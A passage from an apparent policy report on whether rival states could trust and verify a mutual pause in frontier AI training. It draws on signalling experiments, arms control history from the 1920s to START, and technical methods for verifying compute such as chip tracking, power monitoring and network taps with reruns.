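Quek concludes that reducible costs are the only kind that improve credibility even when they are low. The ratings suggest a simpler and safer conclusion, that people believe a sender who would lose heavily by backing down, and that a refund for following through works about as well as a penalty for backing down. X got a refund for carrying out its threat in the reducible-cost version and paid a penalty for backing down in the tied-hands version. In both, backing down left X worse off than following through by the same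 amount, 2 or 10. Respondents rated the two versions nearly the same, at 4.04 and 4.18 for the lower cost and 4.95 and 4.91 for the higher. The ratings differ mainly at a cost of 0, where X had nothing at stake in either version but respondents gave 3.11 to one and 4.45 to the other. Wording alone therefore moved the average by 1.34 points, more than a high sunk cost did.

The experiment tested only a full refund, but Quek describes other ways in which effort or expense now can make a promise easier to keep later. A threat to move out is more believable from someone who has already packed. Similarly, a developer that moves its researchers from frontier training to commercial products has already absorbed part of the disruption a pause would cause, so its offer to pause is easier to believe.

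### Restraint is harder to read than aggression

Quek's respondents were judging threats, but an offer to pause is a promise of restraint. *Quick on the Draw*, an article on how Americans interpret other states' signals, notes that most experiments in this field have tested hostile signals and few have tested reassurance. Its own survey experiment tested both on a representative sample of the US public. Respondents took it as credible evidence of hostility when a foreign state mobilised a small part of its army, but did not see it as conciliatory when the state removed even a large part.

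Signalling theory predicts that a troop withdrawal should reveal more about a state's intentions than a build-up, because a hostile state would lose by withdrawing, while a frightened state that was willing to cooperate might also build up. Respondents' scepticism about withdrawals could still be partly reasonable if they thought the troops could quickly return. A unilateral halt to AI training could also be quickly reversed. If people judge AI programmes as they judge armies, one new data centre could alarm a rival more than a long halt would reassure it.

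To test reassurance, Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play Kydd's two-round game for money at Purdue University. In each game, every player was randomly assigned benign or hostile payoffs and told only the chance that the partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The second-round payoffs ranged from nothing to $1, with outcomes ranked as in Kydd's model, and the first-round stakes ranged from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second. After seeing the partner's first move, players guessed whether the partner was benign or hostile, earning $0.50 if correct, and stated how sure they were.

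The results matched the direction of Kydd's predictions. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves when the first-round stakes were lowest and nearly 85 per cent when they were highest, so players put more trust in a partner who had cooperated at the highest stakes. As the theory predicts, benign pairs were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate.

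But they cooperated much less often than the theory predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, every benign pair should have cooperated in the second round. When the three levels of trust are pooled, the highest cooperation rate at any level of stakes was just over 40 per cent. Even when players knew there was a two-thirds chance that their partner was benign, the highest rate was 54 per cent. When the chance was one third, between 60 and 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate, even at intermediate stakes.

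Many players lost money by being too pessimistic. Benign players defected 43 per cent of the time when they should have cooperated in the first round. With high trust and first-round stakes of 0.6, cooperating at the start was worth $0.91 on average and defecting $0.65. Yoder and Haynes also found that when a partner cooperated, players who had cooperated themselves raised their trust by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those who had defected raised it by 0.19. The defectors guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the cooperators.

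Because a pause needs both sides, pessimism can prevent one more often than it leads any single player to defect. If each of two benign players defects 43 per cent of the time, both cooperate in only 0.57 × 0.57, or about 32 per cent, of their games. So even if only a minority of players assume the worst, they can prevent cooperation in most games between willing rivals.

Players did not become more trusting with practice, although each session ran for at least 24 games. Some players may have defected simply because they disliked risk. Players couldn't talk to or inspect each other, or resume racing after discovering a cheat, all of which a verified pause would allow. The cooperation rates therefore show how much cooperation a costly first move produces by itself, and two governments with inspectors might cooperate more.

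People can also trust a costly signal too much. Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, compared promises that took more or less effort to send. Recipients trusted the laborious promises more often, but their senders were not significantly more trustworthy. A laborious promise may be just as hard to send for someone who intends to keep it as for someone who doesn't. Similarly, a government could win unearned trust by holding a long summit or publishing an elaborate safety report, if it would have done so whatever its intentions.

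Recipients acted as if the costlier promises were more reliable, but when Bradley asked them directly, they said they did not believe this. Opinion surveys may therefore be a poor guide to how people would respond to a real offer.

### How prior views change the message

Quek's scenario used unnamed countries to keep out people's existing opinions of real ones. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) studied those opinions in two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds in response to costly signals, so the signals pushed opinions further apart. Kertzer and colleagues interpret this as motivated scepticism, a tendency to accept information that fits one's wider beliefs and dismiss information that doesn't.

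Opinions can also move apart when everyone reasons correctly. In the earlier example, where a willing B always held and an unwilling B held half the time, seeing B hold raised an estimate that B was willing from 0.5 to 0.67. Someone who started at 0.2 should go up only to 0.33, so the gap between the two estimates grows from 30 to 33 percentage points. Someone who thinks an unwilling B is just as likely to hold as a willing one should not change their estimate.

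The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If sceptics think a signal was easy to fake, B can send one that is harder to fake. If they would dismiss any evidence of B's goodwill, a better signal will do little to persuade them, so B should offer inspections strong enough for A to agree to a pause without trusting B.

People also tend to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it, which is called reactive devaluation. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger found that people rated an arms proposal differently depending on who they believed had written it. Some suspicion is reasonable, because B will propose terms that suit B. But a party that marks down terms merely because its rival proposed them may reject a pause it would have been glad to propose itself.

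Reactive devaluation could be harder to overcome than distrust because it lowers the value A puts on the agreement. In the earlier base case, a joint pause was worth 10 to A and racing alone was worth 8. If A values the same pause at 7 because B drafted it, A will refuse even when certain that B would comply. It may help to have a mediator or a neutral group of scientists present the text, or to let A put its own name to it.

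### From students and voters to leaders

Experiments on students and members of the public can show whether people grasp the logic of a signal at all, but leaders have more experience, better advice and much more to lose. Yoder and Haynes argue that if policymakers are more rational than undergraduates, the direction of their results should hold for policymakers too, but the low rates of cooperation might not. They add that their subjects included economics majors from a highly ranked programme, who probably understand such games better than most people. But they also cite Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz, who found that undergraduates and military officers made different choices, gathered different amounts of information and responded differently to uncertainty.

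A few experiments have tested leaders directly. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment on decision makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Tying hands and sinking costs both affected how resolved the leaders judged a state to be, and they affected the public's judgments too. This supports using public samples as a first approximation of leaders. But the experiment tested only judgments of resolve, so it doesn't show that leaders would believe a costly promise of restraint as readily as a costly threat.

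The leaders also disagreed about how credible the signals were. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues attributed this more to the leaders' general dispositions on foreign policy than to their military or political experience. A party planning a unilateral hold therefore needs to know who in the other government will interpret it, because a hold that reassures one cabinet might not reassure the next.

Evidence from real crises is harder to interpret than evidence from experiments. Quek gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to propose a peaceful end to the crisis, shortly after receiving a report that the United States had ordered hospitals to prepare for casualties. Quek counts this order as a signal with reducible costs, because the preparations would have made a war less harmful to the Americans. But the key intelligence Khrushchev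 saw also included a raised alert for US forces and a journalist's leak that the United States was about to intervene in Cuba, so nobody can tell how much the hospital order contributed to his proposal.

Public opinion can also influence leaders' decisions. *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies* describes an experiment in which members of the Israeli parliament considered a crisis after receiving randomly varied information about what the public wanted. They were more willing to use force when told the public favoured it, and they expected serious political damage if they defied the public. If leaders treat AI agreements the same way, public distrust of the rival could stop a government from accepting a pause that its own experts recommend. The finding comes from a democracy, so it is a weaker guide to how far China's leaders would follow Chinese opinion.

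### What a survey about slowing AI can reveal

If leaders do follow their publics, A could use surveys of B's citizens as evidence about B. An anonymous respondent has less reason to bluff than a diplomat. But similar questions can measure different parts of a respondent's valuation, so it makes sense to compare their wording before their results. The table lists four questions a pollster could ask in B's country and, for each, which of the rankings described earlier lead to a yes.

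| Question | A yes means | Rankings that lead to a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Should AI development slow down? | Unclear, because the respondent must guess what A would do | Any, depending on the guess |
| Would it be better for both countries to slow down than for both to race? | R > P | Assurance and prisoner's dilemma |
| If inspectors confirmed that A had stopped, should we stop too? | R > T | Assurance |
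| Should we slow down even if A does not? | S > P | None of the three, though Chicken fits |

Only the third question identifies a willing rival. If a large majority favoured a mutual slowdown on the second question, that would rule out deadlock for most respondents, but they might still want their country to cheat. If support fell sharply from the second question to the third, A would have reason to insist on strong inspection.

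The condition in the third question also needs careful wording. Suppose 45 per cent of respondents would stop "if A agreed to stop", and 70 per cent would stop if inspectors had confirmed that A had stopped. The additional 25 per cent would be people who want a joint pause but doubt A's word. A pollster who asked only about an agreement would count them as unwilling, even though verification could persuade them to stop.

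In simulation games, players act as governments and AI developers. If they choose their own goals and fail to reach a deal, an observer also can't easily tell whether they distrusted each other or preferred to race. Organisers can distinguish these explanations by secretly assigning each player's payoffs, as Yoder and Haynes did, and asking players to estimate one another's willingness before and after each signal or inspection. They could also run the same scenario with and without inspectors. If willing players reached more deals with inspectors but their estimates of each other stayed the same, inspection would have helped them reach deals without increasing their trust.

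## Arms control history: how rivals' intentions were judged

Arms control offers the closest precedents for a verified pause, because each side had to decide whether the other would accept a limit and keep to it. Historians can read what officials privately wrote about a rival, and sometimes can also learn what the rival was doing at the time.

### Leaders and analysts relied on different evidence

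In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Yarhi-Milo studied how British officials judged Nazi Germany's long-term aims in the 1930s, and how the Carter administration and the second Reagan administration judged the Soviet Union's. For her 2013 article on the same three cases, *In the Eye of the Beholder*, she reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

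Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of how observers judge a rival's intentions. If they respond to actions that require a sacrifice, they should change their minds when the rival signs an arms treaty. If they respond to military capabilities, they should change their minds only once weapons start to disappear. Her own explanation, selective attention, is that leaders trust evidence that fits their existing views or that they have experienced vividly, such as a meeting with the other side's leader. Intelligence agencies, in this account, rely on what they are best at measuring, usually weapons.

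Carter and his two main foreign policy advisers disagreed about what Soviet interventions meant. The table shows whether each thought the Soviet Union was expansionist (determined to extend its power) or merely opportunistic.

| | After the intervention in Ethiopia, 1978 | After the invasion of Afghanistan, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Zbigniew Brzezinski, national security adviser | Expansionist | Expansionist |
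| Jimmy Carter | Opportunistic | Expansionist |
| Cyrus Vance, secretary of state | Opportunistic | Opportunistic |

Vance saw even the invasion of Afghanistan as an aberration with a mainly defensive motive. Carter changed his mind, partly because he thought he had reached an understanding with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev at a summit six months earlier and felt betrayed. None of the three cited the Soviet military build-up to explain his view of Soviet aims, although doing so would have helped Brzezinski's case. The intelligence agencies' joint estimates relied heavily on the build-up, and the agencies that thought Soviet forces were stronger also thought Soviet aims were more aggressive.

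Reagan's advisers were divided too. Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, came to believe that Soviet aims had changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. Reagan gave great weight to his four summits with Gorbachev. He was also impressed when people whose names he had privately given Gorbachev began to receive exit permits, though this required little sacrifice from Moscow. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence until late 1987, never changed his mind. Yarhi-Milo quotes him as writing in 1990 that neither the Soviet concessions on missiles nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its aggressive designs.

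These findings are a problem for models such as Kydd's, in which everyone who sees a party cooperate learns the same thing from it. Such models can allow observers to start with different levels of trust, but Weinberger behaved like the sceptic described earlier, who thinks an unwilling rival would make the same concessions as a willing one. Whether an act distinguishes a willing rival from an unwilling one therefore depends partly on who is judging it. A government that wants to show it would accept a pause may need to offer evidence that the other side's leaders can see for themselves, as well as evidence that their analysts can count.

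Yarhi-Milo does not ask whether the observers were right, because that would require knowing what Soviet and German leaders believed about their own intentions. Still, personal impressions have a poor record in her three cases. Reagan's served him well, but Carter's rapport with Brezhnev did not last the year, and Neville Chamberlain came home from his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 believing Hitler would keep his word. All three cases involve democracies judging dictatorships, so they are a weaker guide to how Beijing would judge Washington.

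### Washington, 1921–22: reading the rival's cables

At the Washington Naval Conference, which opened in November 1921, the United States proposed that Japan keep a fleet of battleships and other large warships 60 percent the size of the American one. Japan's delegates insisted on 70 percent. American codebreakers led by Herbert Yardley were reading the cables between the delegates and Tokyo. In late November, Tokyo told the delegates to avoid a clash with the United States and, if necessary, to retreat to 65 percent and then to 60 in return for limits on Pacific fortifications. The Americans held out for 60 percent, and in December Japan accepted it in exchange for a freeze on new bases in much of the western Pacific.

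The Americans had correctly inferred that Japan would rather accept the smaller ratio than race. Fearon thought rivals have reason to misrepresent this kind of private information. The United States got it from stolen cables, which were good evidence because Tokyo didn't know that anyone else was reading them. But the American delegation might have held out for six anyway, so it is hard to say how much the cables changed the result.

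The cables also revealed only what one Japanese government would accept in 1921. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 a later government gave notice that Japan would leave the treaty, which it did at the end of 1936.

In the meantime, other countries did not have to rely on Japan's intentions. Coe and Vaynman explain that large warships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty thought inspections were clearly unnecessary. Spies could miss small excesses in tonnage, and some Japanese cruisers did exceed their limit, but no navy could have hidden a new battleship for long.

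### The test moratorium of 1958–61

In late 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban in Geneva. They had no treaty and no inspectors. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not resume unless the Western powers did. France, which was not part of the arrangement, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

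American officials worried mainly that the Soviet Union was testing secretly underground, which the seismometers of the time could not rule out. No good evidence has emerged that it was, but on 30 August 1961 Moscow announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. A series of that size takes months to prepare, and Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists in July that tests would resume.

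Sceptics were therefore wrong to expect hidden cheating, which apparently did not happen. But anyone who took almost three years of Soviet restraint as evidence of more to come underestimated how much it depended on circumstances. By the summer of 1961, the two sides were in a crisis over Berlin, and the Soviet Union was well behind in long-range missiles.

The American response also shows why the time needed to restart matters. The United States tested underground within about two weeks of the Soviet Union's resumption, but it did not begin new atmospheric tests until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union had. In March 1962, President Kennedy said the country would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. Inspectors who looked only for explosions would have found nothing before 1 September 1961, so they would also have had to watch for preparations at the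 test sites.

The United States had meanwhile interpreted the moratorium in its own favour. In 1960 and 1961, its Los Alamos laboratory secretly ran about three dozen experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which officials did not count as tests. If Soviet leaders had discovered them, they might reasonably have seen them as cheating. An AI pause could raise similar suspicions if the parties have not agreed how much computing power an experiment may use before it counts as frontier training.

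### Gorbachev's test moratorium and troop cuts

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Americans went on testing, but he extended the halt several times. In the summer of 1986, his government let private American scientists set up seismometers near its main test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

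The Soviet testing halt did not persuade the Reagan administration, which objected that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests while the United States still had new weapons to test. In December 1985, four months into the halt, Reagan said that he had yet to see a break from past Soviet behaviour. According to Yarhi-Milo, Reagan continued to see Soviet aims as expansionist until mid-1987.

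Gorbachev's later conduct suggests that this judgement of his aims was mistaken, but the administration had some reason to treat the moratorium as weak evidence. A hostile Soviet Union that had finished its tests could have stopped for a while without losing much, and could have resumed at any time. This explanation became less plausible as the halt went on, because a state that wanted to modernise its weapons would have been falling behind an American programme that never stopped.

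Gorbachev could also have misread the American response. In January 1986, he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000 and got no positive answer. In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton cite new evidence that Reagan and Shultz took the proposal seriously but met strong resistance from their own government and NATO allies. A rival's failure to answer an offer is therefore poor evidence that its leaders would refuse it.

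Reagan and Shultz changed their minds about Soviet intentions in stages. Gorbachev's acceptance of the American proposal on intermediate-range missiles in 1987 did much to change their view. In the spring of 1988, the first withdrawals from Afghanistan and a plan for competitive elections persuaded them. An unwilling Soviet leader would have found these steps much harder to fake than a pause in testing, because they meant giving up territory and political control that Moscow could not easily recover.

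In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw a large part of the Soviet forces in Eastern Europe and cut the army by half a million troops. Yarhi-Milo notes that American assessments of the military balance did not change until late 1989, when the cuts had begun, although historians often treat the announcement itself as a signal that nobody could dismiss. The delay matches the division she found between leaders and intelligence analysts. Reagan had already decided that Gorbachev was sincere by the time of the announcement, while the analysts waited for actual reductions in Soviet forces.

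### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention when it opened in 1972. The convention bans developing or possessing biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. American officials accepted the lack of inspections partly because they thought these weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and officials could naturally assume that Moscow would see little reason to cheat.

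The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It hid much of the programme in an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States voiced its suspicions in 1980, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments did not learn the programme's scale until a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

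The Americans had assumed that the Soviet Union valued biological weapons as little as they did. Some Soviet scientists made the opposite mistake. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were still running a secret programme. Nixon had ended the American programme, but without inspections the Soviet scientists had no good way to confirm this.

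Detecting a violation also achieves little if the side that detects it does not respond. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to call out violations and act on them because it wants to protect the arms control process. Sverdlovsk fits this only partly, since the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union, but the accusation did not stop the programme.

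Such reluctance weakens deterrence, and better monitoring can't fix that. In the earlier deterrence condition, a rival that valued racing alone at 20 would comply if the chance of being caught in time was at least 0.63. If inspectors would catch it with probability 0.8 but it expects the other side to respond only half the time, the effective probability is 0.4, so it cheats.

### What made intrusive inspection acceptable

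The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all land-based intermediate-range missiles. Satellites could count missile silos, but these missiles travelled on launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time, and the Soviet Union refused.

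According to Coe and Vaynman, the talks succeeded the second time because both sides found that inspection would expose less than they had feared. The Americans realised they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into their most sensitive factories. They settled for permanent monitoring at one production plant on each side and visits to declared sites.

At the Soviet plant, the permitted SS-25 missile had a first stage almost identical to that of the banned SS-20. American engineers therefore developed an X-ray scanner that could measure the second stage through the missile's canister. This measurement revealed whether the missile was banned but not how it worked. The Americans knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought it could not hide enough to matter.

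Soviet leaders had also become less worried about what inspectors would see. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in 1986, the chief of the general staff complained that foreigners would see the shameful state of Soviet divisions in Europe. The political leaders concluded that the generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment. By 1987, Soviet negotiators were offering to let inspectors inside missile factories, although the Americans had asked only to station them at the gates.

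American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have tolerated at home, because they were confident Moscow would refuse and take the blame. This complicates the earlier suggestion that a party can learn about its rival by offering a pause with strong inspection. A strict offer is informative about the party making it only if that party would admit the same inspectors.

Historians disagree about whether the INF Treaty depended on trust. In *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, Greiner argues that the missiles would have stayed in Europe if Reagan and Gorbachev had not come to trust each other. But the two sides were still arguing about verification in the last weeks of negotiations, after they had agreed on what to ban, which suggests that trust alone was not enough.

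In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that doubt about a rival's intentions helped make the treaty possible. In Vaynman's account, states that are sure a rival will cheat don't negotiate. If political upheaval makes them less sure, a deal becomes worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had spent part of the previous winter working out what the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republicans' midterm losses meant for Reagan.

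The belief threshold from the start of the report gives the same result. In the base case, A needed to be 67 per cent confident that B would pause, or 33 per cent with early warning. Suppose that a change of government raises A's confidence from 10 to 40 per cent. A still thinks that B will probably race, but a pause with good monitoring is now worthwhile and one without it is not. (Vaynman also describes friendly states that become less sure of each other and write down an informal arrangement, usually with only light reporting.)

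Inspection seems to have done little to change Reagan's view of Soviet intentions. In May 1988, before the first INF inspectors arrived that July, he said that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era. Gorbachev's agreement to the treaty did influence him, but the intelligence agencies judged that the treaty had not reduced the Soviet Union's ability to wage a nuclear war.

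The START treaty of 1991 required more checking because it limited long-range weapons without banning them. Inspectors had to verify numbers as well as look for forbidden missiles. They could count the warheads on a missile, though covers hid the warheads' design, and the two sides exchanged data from missile tests. These inspections gave analysts regular, first-hand evidence of the other side's capabilities. According to Yarhi-Milo, intelligence agencies already use such evidence to judge intentions, so regular inspections might eventually have changed their estimates even though a summit would not.

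A refusal to admit inspectors can be as misleading as a promise. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that had hidden its weapons programmes. American officials took this as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide. But Iraq also had reason to fear that inspections would endanger Saddam, because the same office guarded his life, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. The officials were therefore wrong about its activities but closer to the truth about its intentions.

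### How rare arms control has been

Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, less than one a year and only slightly more than the number of wars between states. This broad count includes demilitarised zones, agreements between states on fairly good terms, and treaties that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. Voluntary limits between serious rivals, the nearest equivalent to an AI pause, must be rarer still.

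Coe and Vaynman found the transparency–security trade-off in the arms competitions among the great powers between the world wars, between the superpowers in the Cold War, and between the United States and Iraq. These competitions made up almost two fifths of world arming, but that does not mean the trade-off caused that much arming.

Rivals' agreements tended to limit what they could monitor. Between the wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on missiles and bombers that would have required inspectors. By 1972, satellites could count missile silos, and the two countries agreed to limit launchers rather than missiles. This left both countries free to put several warheads on each missile, and both did. A pause that limited only large data centres might similarly push developers towards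 methods that need less computing power.

### How far the cases apply to AI

The four main cases are well known partly because they ended in surprise or betrayal. Quiet compliance attracts less attention, and unanswered offers may leave few records. American archives are also more open than Russian or Chinese ones. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, recommends looking beyond the US–Russian relationship. It argues that arms control has been possible in both tense and calmer periods, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

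Hindsight makes past observers look more foolish or more perceptive than they were. An official who in 1986 put the chance that Gorbachev was sincere at 20 per cent may have weighed the evidence sensibly. Intentions can also change. Gorbachev may not have planned in 1985 to give up as much as he later did, in which case nobody could have discovered that intention at the time.

AI resembles some of these weapons much more than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, which creates a dilemma for cooperation. The interwar powers faced this dilemma with aircraft. American officials ruled out limits on military planes because they could not verify where the civilian industry ended, and factories that made commercial aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. A company can switch a data centre between serving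 customers and training a new model even more easily.

Like building a battleship, a very large training run takes time and needs a conspicuous site. A new algorithm or a stolen copy of a model is more like a biological agent, because it is small enough to hide and a legitimate laboratory might have it anyway. Deleting a model proves little if a copy exists elsewhere, whereas a missile destroyed in front of an inspector is gone for good. The nuclear test moratorium is a close precedent for a halt in training, because in both cases a party can keep its scientists and equipment ready and resume when it chooses.

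Private ownership of AI developers does not by itself prevent inspection. Soviet inspectors spent years at the gate of a privately run rocket plant in Utah, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit commercial chemical factories. The greater difficulty in comparing AI with earlier arms control is that AI companies decide for themselves what to train, while missile makers built what their governments ordered. A government judging a rival's promise therefore also has to ask whether the rival could make its companies stop.

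Judging a rival's intentions may also take too long. The INF talks began in 1980 and produced a treaty in 1987. Reagan took about two and a half years and four summits to revise his view of Soviet intentions, while in Gan's example cooperation can no longer be sustained after 19 months.

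## Technical studies: what verification could detect, and how fast

The models of a verified pause reduce monitoring to one number, the chance of catching a breakout in time. In the earlier example, that chance had to reach 63 per cent if racing alone was worth 20 to B. Whether inspectors could achieve this depends on how well they could tell where each side's AI chips are, what the chips are being used for, and whether research continues elsewhere.

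Most proposals start with chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and few companies own that many. *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists several things states could verify now or soon, including how much computing power a developer has, where it is, and how the developer divides it between training and running models.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 interviews with specialists and considers projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Each party declares its data centres and what it uses them for. Inspectors then check whether the chips did the declared work, whether that work obeyed the rules, whether the same chips also did something undeclared, and whether the party has other chips that it left out.

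A party that cheats has to evade only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors catch 95 per cent of breaches at declared data centres but only 30 per cent at hidden ones, the probability of detection, d, in the deterrence condition is about 0.3.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors can follow chips from the factory or search for the buildings that house them. Baker and colleagues describe a version of the first approach in which inspectors would check the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from manufacture to destruction. If 2 per cent of declared chips have gone missing, checking only 150 gives inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing. But the sample can include only declared chips, so inspectors would need other evidence, such as manufacturers' sales records, to find chips that a country bought before the agreement and never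 listed.

Satellites can help to find data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as an independent check on the construction and operation of data centres, about which public information is often incomplete. Baker and colleagues class the images as a supplement, because a government could build underground or spread a training run over many smaller sites. But hiding a data centre is risky. Satellites would miss one built under water, but few companies know how to build one there, and their staff might reveal the project.

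*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten essay by a contributor to the AI Futures Project's plan, reports the project's estimate that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records would lead to many of the others. In a podcast summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that a country could declare. Both figures are estimates, not counts from a country that was trying to hide chips.

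Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. A pause in frontier training would largely avoid this problem, because that training takes place in data centres.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they still have to tell whether it is serving customers or training a new model. The simplest instrument for this is a power meter, because training and serving customers tend to draw electricity in different patterns. A data centre that is secretly doing extra work will also use more power than its declared work needs, or finish the declared work suspiciously slowly. But a small project could go undetected if its power use falls within the meters' margin of error.

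Network taps, which copy some of the data passing between servers, give more exact evidence. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), combines them with recomputation. The operator declares each job, and the taps record its inputs and outputs. The operator must commit to these records before inspectors choose which to examine. The inspectors then rerun a random selection of jobs on a computer they trust, which is cut off from outside networks, and check whether the results match the records.

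How quickly inspectors detect secret training depends on how many jobs they rerun. If 1 per cent of a data centre's jobs are secret training and a rerun always exposes them, inspectors who rerun 300 random jobs have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. At ten reruns a day, that takes a month. If B limits its secret work to 0.1 per cent of jobs, inspectors need ten months for the same confidence, but B's project also runs at a tenth of the speed.

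An operator could give inspectors a record of training that never happened. Baker and colleagues say inspectors would need further tests to catch such fakes. Taps are of little use on encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key, and monitoring every link between chips would require redesigned networking hardware.

Chips could instead record their own activity. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could sign a certificate for each job showing which code and data produced which model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, is meant to let inspectors test a model without seeing its contents. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined.

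A determined government could probably defeat the present versions of these security technologies. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Each side would also distrust any security hardware that the other had made. Aarne and Petrie propose pairing the guarantee processors described earlier, with one made by each bloc. The device would lock if their outputs differed, so neither bloc could exploit a backdoor in the processor it made. They think the plan could still be viable if pairing raised the cost of the security measures from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost.

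All these methods bring inspectors close to a developer's secrets, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control. Baker and colleagues would limit the exposure by having inspectors run their tests on a "trusted cluster". The inspectors would supply and operate its computers, while the inspected party would control what left the building. If the inspected party let out at most 1,000 bits a second, a model with a trillion parameters, at eight bits each, would take about 250 years to leak, but a page of notes on a new training method would take less than a minute. The limit protects models much better than ideas, so a developer whose lead comes from its ideas has an honest reason to object.

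### Staff, spies and research elsewhere

Inspectors would depend on people to find a small team working out a better algorithm on ordinary computers, because a chip count won't reveal it. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between inspectors and staff, anonymous reporting, rewards for whistleblowers, and interviews that might expose a false story. Each country's intelligence agencies would also keep looking, without needing the other side's permission.

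Large projects are harder to keep secret because more people know about them. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of exposing a secret project in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 94 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a team of 20.

In practice, staff don't decide independently whether to blow the whistle, since a government can select and watch all of them. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for 17 years, despite its many employees. Whistleblowers may also become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, although people would probably still build and maintain the data centres.

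### What exists and what has to be built

| Method | Available at short notice | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Declarations, sales records, spot checks | Tracing of chips already sold, identifiers that are hard to forge |
| Satellites and site visits | Images of large sites, inspections, cameras | Reliable ways to find dispersed or buried sites |
| Power monitoring | Ordinary meters | Sensors and models that convert power use into an estimate of computation |
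| Taps and reruns | Commodity networking parts, draft protocols | Secure taps, trusted clusters, tests for faked records |
| On-chip security | Early commercial versions | Designs that can withstand a hostile state |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Established methods | Protection for staff against their own government |
| National intelligence | In use already | Ways to share findings without exposing sources |

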